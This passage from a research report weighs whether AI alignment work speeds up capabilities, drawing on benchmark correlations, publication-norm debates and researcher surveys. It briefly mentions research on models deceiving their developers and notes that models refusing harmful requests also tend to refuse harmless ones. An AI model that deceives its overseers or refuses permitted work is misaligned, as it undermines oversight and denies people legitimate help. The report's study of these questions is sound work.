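The measured overlap between safety and capability can depend as much on the choice of metric as on the topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly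 calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better. The Brier score therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

### How well the figures hold up

The sample of 26 models is small, so the correlations are imprecise. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81, and from about −0.66 to 0.02 for BBQ Ambiguous's correlation of −0.37. The strong correlations are fairly secure, but some of the weak ones could be close to zero or fairly large. Many of the models belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest.

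*Safety, or Just Capability* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations between safety and capability benchmarks can change greatly with the models and metric used. The study tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but across 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. For the same 20 models, a measure that also counts correctly identified unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. A researcher could therefore describe R-Judge as a test of capability or as nearly independent of it, depending on the metric.

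A larger study supports part of the original finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same topic. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests did not correlate strongly with capability. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

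Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

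Their most awkward result for this kind of research is that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a model, resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same topic. Jailbreak tests usually rely on a model or classifier to grade free answers, while most capability tests have fixed answers. Jailbreak resistance may therefore look more independent of capability than it is, because the tests are graded differently.

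### Why a correlation does not measure spillover

Even a perfectly reliable correlation across models wouldn't show how much alignment research speeds up capabilities, which is the question the dilution argument raises. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Training compute plays a similar role for language models. Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a correlation of 0.83 with TruthfulQA and 0.80 with MT-Bench, about the same as the capability score did. Larger models do better on both safety and capability tests, but this isn't evidence that research on truthfulness made them better at mathematics.

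Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in how companies train them. When Wang and colleagues did this with an expanded set of about 40 models, some correlations between capability and two measures of safety were positive and others negative, and they averaged close to zero. They caution that none of their comparisons is causal, and each developer contributed only a few models.

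A high correlation is still useful to someone choosing a project, because it suggests that the safety score will improve anyway as models grow. A year spent raising TruthfulQA scores might add little to what larger models would have achieved by default. This is a reason to expect less safety progress from such work, but it leaves open how much the work adds to capabilities.

### Testing one method before and after

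To measure spillover directly, a researcher has to test the same model's capability before and after applying the safety method. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work. They note, for example, that the Brier score may be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model. But they doubt researchers will keep holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because later robustness studies dropped similar controls. They would prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design.

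Goodfire's experiment with rewards from probes cut made-up claims by 58%. By the standard of Hendrycks and Mazeika, this improved safety without a measurable gain in general capability.

Other methods reduce capability. In 2024 Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues, who created WMDP, tested a way to make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge. They applied it to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and its score on MMLU fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. A company that adopted this method would lose a little general capability.

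These tests can miss the spillover that matters most. RLHF might have passed one, since it at first lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard benchmarks, yet it led to ChatGPT. The study of induction heads was not meant to improve any model, so there was no capability gain to measure, but it helped other researchers design H3. A before-and-after test measures only how a method, as its inventors used it, affects the capabilities they chose to measure, so it can't detect what others will build from the idea.

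### From a measured gain to time saved

Suppose a method for making models more truthful also raises general capability by 0.03 units on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the gain is worth 0.03 / 0.55 of a year, or about 20 days of progress. This estimate replaces the whole earlier formula for time saved, including its guess about the share of work that spills over, because it is calculated from the capability gain rather than the research effort.

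The 20-day figure holds only if the developer closest to dangerous AI uses the method and it works equally well on that developer's largest models. If there is only a one in four chance of both, the expected gain is five days. A method that lowers capability doesn't cause a corresponding delay, because companies racing to build more powerful AI can decline to use it.

Accounting for lead time could reduce the figure much further. If another team would have published an equally good method six months later, models are 20 days ahead only during those six months. A dangerous system that arrives after that comes no sooner than it would have anyway, unless the better models have sped up research or attracted investment in the meantime. No benchmark measures how long the other team would have taken.

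The method's benefit to alignment is even harder to express in days, because safety has no comparable scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 77%. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The ratio of safety gained to capability gained therefore depends on which kind of safety a researcher measures.

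### Funding projects below a threshold

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes using such measurements to decide which alignment research to fund. A regulator would help AI companies share data and computing power, and charge them a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting speed-up. It would spend the fees on alignment research, but only on projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold.

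In Kapelko's model, a project with correlation ρ puts a share ρ of its money into speeding up capabilities and 1 − ρ into safety. The highest acceptable value of ρ is A / (A + B). A is larger when money buys safety more efficiently and dangerous AI is further away. B is larger when each dollar spent on capabilities speeds them up more and when more safety work remains. The limit is 0.5 if A and B are equal and 0.2 if B is four times as large as A. In the simpler version of the model, once ρ reaches the limit, no amount of extra funding gets the safety work done before dangerous AI arrives.

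Kapelko's proposal takes its measure of ρ from *Safetywashing*, but a correlation across models doesn't measure the effect of a project. The correlation of 0.81 between TruthfulQA and capability doesn't mean that 81% of a truthfulness grant goes into building stronger models. The correlation for sycophancy is negative, and a share can't be negative. A study like the one on induction heads has no safety score to correlate, and Kapelko admits that there is no agreed test for interpretability and that some overlap can't be removed. Kapelko argues that funders currently measure nothing, so even a crude filter should do no worse. But a filter can do worse if it rejects useful research because larger models happen to score well on the same benchmark.

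Before-and-after tests would give the regulator a better estimate of each method's direct effect, but only after the research had been funded. The threshold would still not account for the crowd of other researchers, since two projects with the same ρ can have very different lead times.

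## What researchers judge and how they decide what to publish

No benchmark measures how long it would have taken someone else to find a result, so alignment researchers have to rely on judgement when deciding whether to publish. They know the field well, but the only opinions collected so far come from small, mostly self-selected groups, and many people in those groups would have to change their own work if they concluded that spillover was large.

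In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways that work that tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts could help capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, although they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might give capabilities researchers an idea, as induction heads did for the designers of H3 and Hyena. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development, because an engineer who can see whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer rounds of training and testing.

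They thought that, apart from H3 and Hyena, studies of particular networks had led to very few capability gains, since most advances had come from broad insights combined with trial and error. This reassured them only a little, because they expected better tools to be more useful for both alignment and capabilities. The lack of spillover might just mean that interpretability was not yet good enough to help with either. They also expected a small number of findings to have most of the impact. So someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

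Secrecy also has drawbacks. Alignment probably needs many people to build on each other's work, and newcomers rarely see documents that circulate privately. Publication also brings criticism and gives academics a reason to join the field. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommended matching the audience to the risk. A researcher can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, release it as a preprint, or submit it to a conference. They would start with the smallest audience for a basic insight into how networks work, because such an insight could change how people design or train them. They saw less risk in detection methods such as probes, and very little in another example of something known.

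### Five opinions

They also asked five people in the field for their views. One thought publishing almost all of this research was straightforwardly good, and that the alignment community had much bigger worries. Stephen Casper observed that techniques for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish them. He thought work that was too risky to publish might often be better not done at all.

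Neel Nanda also cared more about which projects people chose than about what they published afterwards. He wanted researchers to ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, and gave induction heads as an example of the direct effects he worried about. But he thought trying to trace indirect effects, such as drawing people into the field or producing a fundamental insight that someone else builds on, was too difficult and would paralyse researchers. Direct and indirect effects can be hard to tell apart before publication, since induction heads were also an insight about models that other people built on.

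Lucius Bushnaq was more worried. He thought alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that was about as good as GPT-2. Anyone who understood models that well could probably design much better ones. He wanted alignment organisations to agree on ways of sharing sensitive results, including informal promises of secrecy, before they had any to share. The fifth, Nate Soares of MIRI, ideally wanted a large interpretability community that shared its research only internally.

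The five disagreed partly because they were picturing different research. Bushnaq was describing what the field would know if it succeeded, and Nanda was mostly describing what the field was doing in 2023. Someone could consistently accept Nanda's advice for most current projects and Bushnaq's for a future breakthrough.

Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* debated how much one person could affect AI capabilities. One doubted that even Gwern Branwen, whose essays many machine learning researchers have read, explained as much as 0.1% of the variation in capabilities. Another replied that almost nobody explains that much, but that publication norms for the whole community might change the speed of progress by around 10%. These claims are compatible, since a norm affects many people's work at once. The 10% is a guess, and it is far larger than the total spillover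 in the invented example that opened this report.

### The crowd as rivals and as readers

In 2024 Tamsin Leake called on alignment researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely, and to share them only in private with people they trust. She argued that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build just any kind. She concluded that most people who can use a published idea will use it to build dangerous AI sooner.

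She also answered the objection that one person's ideas hardly matter. She argued that the chance of catastrophe depends on many small contributions, so a researcher should ask whether each one helps alignment more than capabilities. If it doesn't, she thought its size mattered little. This resembles Parfit's objection to ignoring effects because they are small. She applied the same reasoning to ideas already public, because drawing attention to them can still help people who had overlooked them.

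A year earlier, a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post had used the same imbalance to argue for publishing. The commenter reasoned that because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, anything that sped up interpretability was good for relative progress.

Ryan Greenblatt made a similar argument in reply to Leake, using rough numbers. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by more than ten to one. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10%. But if they stopped publishing and became half as productive as a result, safety progress would be half as fast. Greenblatt accepted that people concerned about safety may have brought powerful AI much closer, but thought they had done so by working directly on capabilities.

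Leake and Greenblatt agree that many people work on AI capabilities, but disagree about what this implies. Greenblatt sees these people as rivals who produce so much themselves that a little outside help barely matters, while Leake sees them as readers who can make more use of an idea when there are more of them.

A simple example shows a limit of Leake's inference. Suppose a published idea saves one day of work for each of 300 alignment researchers and 3,000 capabilities researchers. The capabilities researchers save ten times as many days in total, but they are also doing ten times as much work, so both fields speed up by the same percentage. That cannot change which field reaches its goal first, so in this case the difference in the fields' sizes is no reason either to publish or to stay silent.

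The result is different if an idea is useless until one reader sees how to turn it into a breakthrough. If each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so for their own field, there is a 26% chance that at least one alignment researcher succeeds and a 95% chance that at least one capabilities researcher does. Leake's conclusion is therefore strongest for the rare ideas that could lead to a breakthrough, which Hobbhahn and Chan would also circulate narrowly, but her policy covers nearly everything else as well.

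Leake also made an argument that depends less on numbers. If people who focus on alignment tend to reason better, they are more likely to have already worked out what they need, so a published idea would help each capabilities researcher more, on average, than each alignment researcher. She offered no evidence for this, and capabilities researchers at frontier labs can learn a lot from unpublished experiments that most alignment researchers never see.

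In the discussion that followed, she softened her position somewhat. She said she mainly wanted people to weigh whether to publish, because many published by default. She also favoured publishing some work on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals, though she thought even this could backfire.

### Why a good idea may have little effect

Leo Gao disagreed with Leake about how useful an idea is to its readers. He thinks it is very hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities much. Researchers hear far more ideas than they can try, he argued, and what they lack is knowledge of which ones are correct. Most are also busy promoting their own, so they ignore a new idea unless it comes with strong evidence or the support of someone they respect.

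If Gao is right, a speculative post is much less likely to cause spillover than a paper that tests its idea. This fits the history of H3, whose designers borrowed from a long study with experiments on many models. More careful alignment research would also be riskier to publish, because its evidence is better.

Gao also worried that fear of spillover stops alignment researchers from thinking clearly. One commenter who agreed with him pointed out that outsiders can't see how far the frontier labs have got, so they tend to overestimate how new their own ideas are. If they are too afraid to test an idea, they may never find out that it doesn't work. The commenter added that deep learning has a long history of brilliant insights that turned out to be useless.

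The longest reply to Leake came from Lawrence Chan, Hobbhahn's co-author. He shared some of her concerns and thought some of the research called alignment is really capabilities research. But as far as he could tell, very few capability insights, if any, had come from alignment work. He suspected the main disagreement was about whether existing alignment research achieves anything. If it doesn't, even a tiny spillover is a good reason to stop, but if it does, one would expect research aimed at alignment to advance alignment more than capabilities.

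Chan also argued that alignment researchers need publication more than capabilities researchers do. A capabilities researcher can test a new training method by checking whether the model predicts text more accurately. There is usually no such test for a theory about how a model might deceive its developers, so a researcher working on one may go wrong for years without criticism from others. This is the opposite of Leake's claim about which group has more to learn from outsiders.

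RLHF is the obvious counterexample to Chan's claim about the record, and one commenter raised it against Greenblatt, who was unconvinced. Chan's claim holds up better for insights than for products, because much of the contribution by Christiano and his colleagues was making an existing method work. But companies can profit from a working method even if it contains no new insight.

The effect of publishing on capabilities also depends on whether it brings new people into alignment. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, wanted to recruit academics aggressively. He expected them to choose topics that also help capabilities, because those are prestigious. But colleagues of his were already producing many capabilities papers, and he thought even dual-use alignment work would be an improvement. Such a recruit speeds up capabilities overall only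 if their alignment work contributes more to capabilities than the research they gave up would have.

### Closing research when it succeeds

In 2023, Soares wrote that he supported interpretability research and thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. He considered the field's growth important and thought secrecy would hinder it. But he expected that if the field ever learned enough to make a real difference to humanity's chances, it would find serious capability improvements first, and he thought it would need to start working in private before it found them. He also thought it much more important for companies to stop publishing direct capabilities research.

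In his view, the dilution argument holds only temporarily. A large crowd may be a good reason to publish interpretability research while it is weak, but not once it offers something the crowd cannot easily find for itself. It is hard to know when to stop, because by the time a result is obviously powerful, researchers may already have published the work that led to it, and others can use that work to reach the same result. A network for sharing results privately would also have to exist by then, as Bushnaq had warned. Soares wanted one that spanned several organisations and whose members promised not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

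Andrew Critch doesn't think even early alignment research is safe. In his view, advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time until powerful AI arrives, because companies almost immediately adopt any method for making an AI do what people want. These methods improve both their products and the tools their engineers use. For example, an obedient AI can help write the code for an unsafe one, and a truthful AI can answer its developers' technical questions.

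Critch bases this on about 15 years of watching the field, and he doesn't estimate how much time is lost. His claim doesn't contradict the dilution argument, because it could be true even if nearly every advance saved only seconds. He also doesn't think that sooner is always worse, and he welcomed the quick release of GPT-4 because it showed the public what was coming. He wants researchers to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them, even when the work is labeled "alignment".

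In the discussion of Leake's post, Oliver Habryka gives another reason why the effect might not be small: methods that make AI more helpful change what investors want to fund as well as what individual researchers do. A method that turns a research project into a profitable product can increase the number of people working on AI, even though one alignment researcher's technical help may be small compared with that of thousands of others.

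### What surveys have asked

The most direct survey evidence comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024). AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, recruited about 125 alignment researchers through forum posts and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. They also greatly underestimated how compatible their colleagues considered progress in alignment and progress in capabilities to be.

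AE Studio interpreted this as support for the dilution argument, suggesting that alignment researchers think capabilities research is moving too fast for their own work to add much. But AE Studio did not ask them why they answered as they did. Someone would give the same answer if they thought that spillover is large but the benefits to alignment are larger, or that "some probability" describes almost any research. Two respondents complained that the questions were unclear. More than 60% of the sample supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development, so indifference to speed probably doesn't explain their answers.

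One commenter abandoned the survey because it was too long, and suspected that it had attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for over a year. Of the 93 donations from the alignment survey, however, 63 went to AI Safety Camp or MATS, two programmes that train new researchers, which gives the commenter's suspicion some support. AE Studio also has a stake in the answer. It says on its website that the alignment methods likely to last are those that also make a model more capable, because developers will have a reason to keep them.

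*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, gives a different impression. One question was what mistakes the AI safety community had made. The experts reached no consensus, but a common answer was that the community had supported the leading AI companies and so contributed to a race between them. This criticism is more about money, talent and reputation than about published research. The sample included nobody from MIRI, whose staff might have been especially critical.

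More recent surveys have mostly left spillover out. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of reliability and security research, and 53 took part. They rated each area's importance and its tractability, meaning how much progress $10 million would buy over two years. An area's score was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating. The top area, forecasting what new abilities models will gain as they grow, scored 21.25 out of a possible 25, based on only three ratings of importance and four of tractability. One respondent worried that this research could also advance dual-use capabilities, which might offset its safety benefits, but the scoring had no way to account for that.

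In July 2026, CaML's *community polls on alignment controversies ii* put 15 statements to alignment researchers and forum readers, but none was about whether alignment research speeds up capabilities. A February 2026 poll of 59 people at a meeting of leaders in the field covered extinction risk, the arrival of AGI and how to divide resources, but not this question.

A funder has asked about acceleration more directly, though only for one programme. In 2023 staff at Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety research, surveyed people on whether it would be harmful to fund better measurements of what AI agents can do, as they were planning to. The person leading the project expected it to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits would outweigh this because better measurements would help convince people of the danger and let governments or companies tie precautions to a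 model's abilities. Open Philanthropy then invited proposals.

None of these surveys asked for an effective crowd size, and nobody has checked Steiner's estimate of ten, which is one person's guess, against other researchers' guesses. A useful survey would ask alignment researchers to name their most important recent result, estimate how many other groups could have produced it within a year, and say how a capabilities researcher might use it. Capabilities researchers could then answer the same questions about those results, since they know better what they would have found on their own.

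### Who uses interpretability research

Some commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post nearly bet on whether leading machine learning engineers, asked for the ten most useful things to read, would name anything by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. The best available study, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), addresses a broader question about language research. It combines a survey of 138 people with an analysis of citations among 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023.

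Papers on interpretability and analysis received more citations from outside their area than from within it, although this was also true of other areas. Research on efficiency, machine learning and large language models cited them especially often. Of the survey respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% had taken research ideas from it. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Respondents who knew the subject best gave it less credit for this progress.

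Respondents considered interpretability least important for engineering large language models, where spillover into capabilities would matter most. Although only a small minority thought it was unimportant overall, 31% thought it was unimportant for that purpose. By contrast, 72% called it very important for work on bias, and 63% for work on reasoning.

Mosbach and colleagues also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers automatically labelled as strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of those outside interpretability proposed new methods. But of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that interpretability had probably not driven the most influential work. That may be too strong, since the other 22 did show a strong influence. We also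 can't tell from a citation how long the citing team would have taken without the earlier paper.

The study is useful evidence that results spread widely and usually have modest effects, but it covers far more than alignment research. Its definition includes any paper mainly aimed at understanding how language systems behave. It leaves out papers at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS that neither cited nor were cited by the original set, and it could easily miss the blog posts in which Anthropic and others have published much of their interpretability research. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents. Only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research, so the engineers whose reading lists the commenters argued about were almost entirely absent.

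A study of co-authorship suggests that safety researchers form a fairly closed group. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The study did not compare safety with capabilities research, though, and people can use a paper without working with its authors.

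### What organisations withhold

AI companies already keep much of their capabilities research secret. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish such work, to avoid speeding up progress, and its cuts to METR's report in October 2026 were consistent with that policy. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Both companies still publish safety research, including a good deal on interpretability.

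This is close to what Soares asked for when he said that direct capabilities research should become private first. We can infer little from it about how much spillover the companies expect, because they also have a commercial reason to keep such research from competitors. The same incentive could lead a company to withhold an alignment method that improves its products, which would leave other companies' models less safe than they could have been.

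MIRI went further in 2018, when it decided to keep most of its new research private by default. This limited spillover but left outsiders with little to judge or build on. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for the opposite, "radical up-front openness", with several teams trying to reproduce each result and find its flaws. Its reason is that alignment has to prevent rare disasters, while mainstream AI research usually aims for good average performance.

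Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal allows some of this, since a small circle of trusted readers can include harsh critics. But readers outside the circle have to trust its members' judgment that a method works, much as readers of METR's report had to trust its conclusions without seeing the main evidence, which Anthropic had removed.
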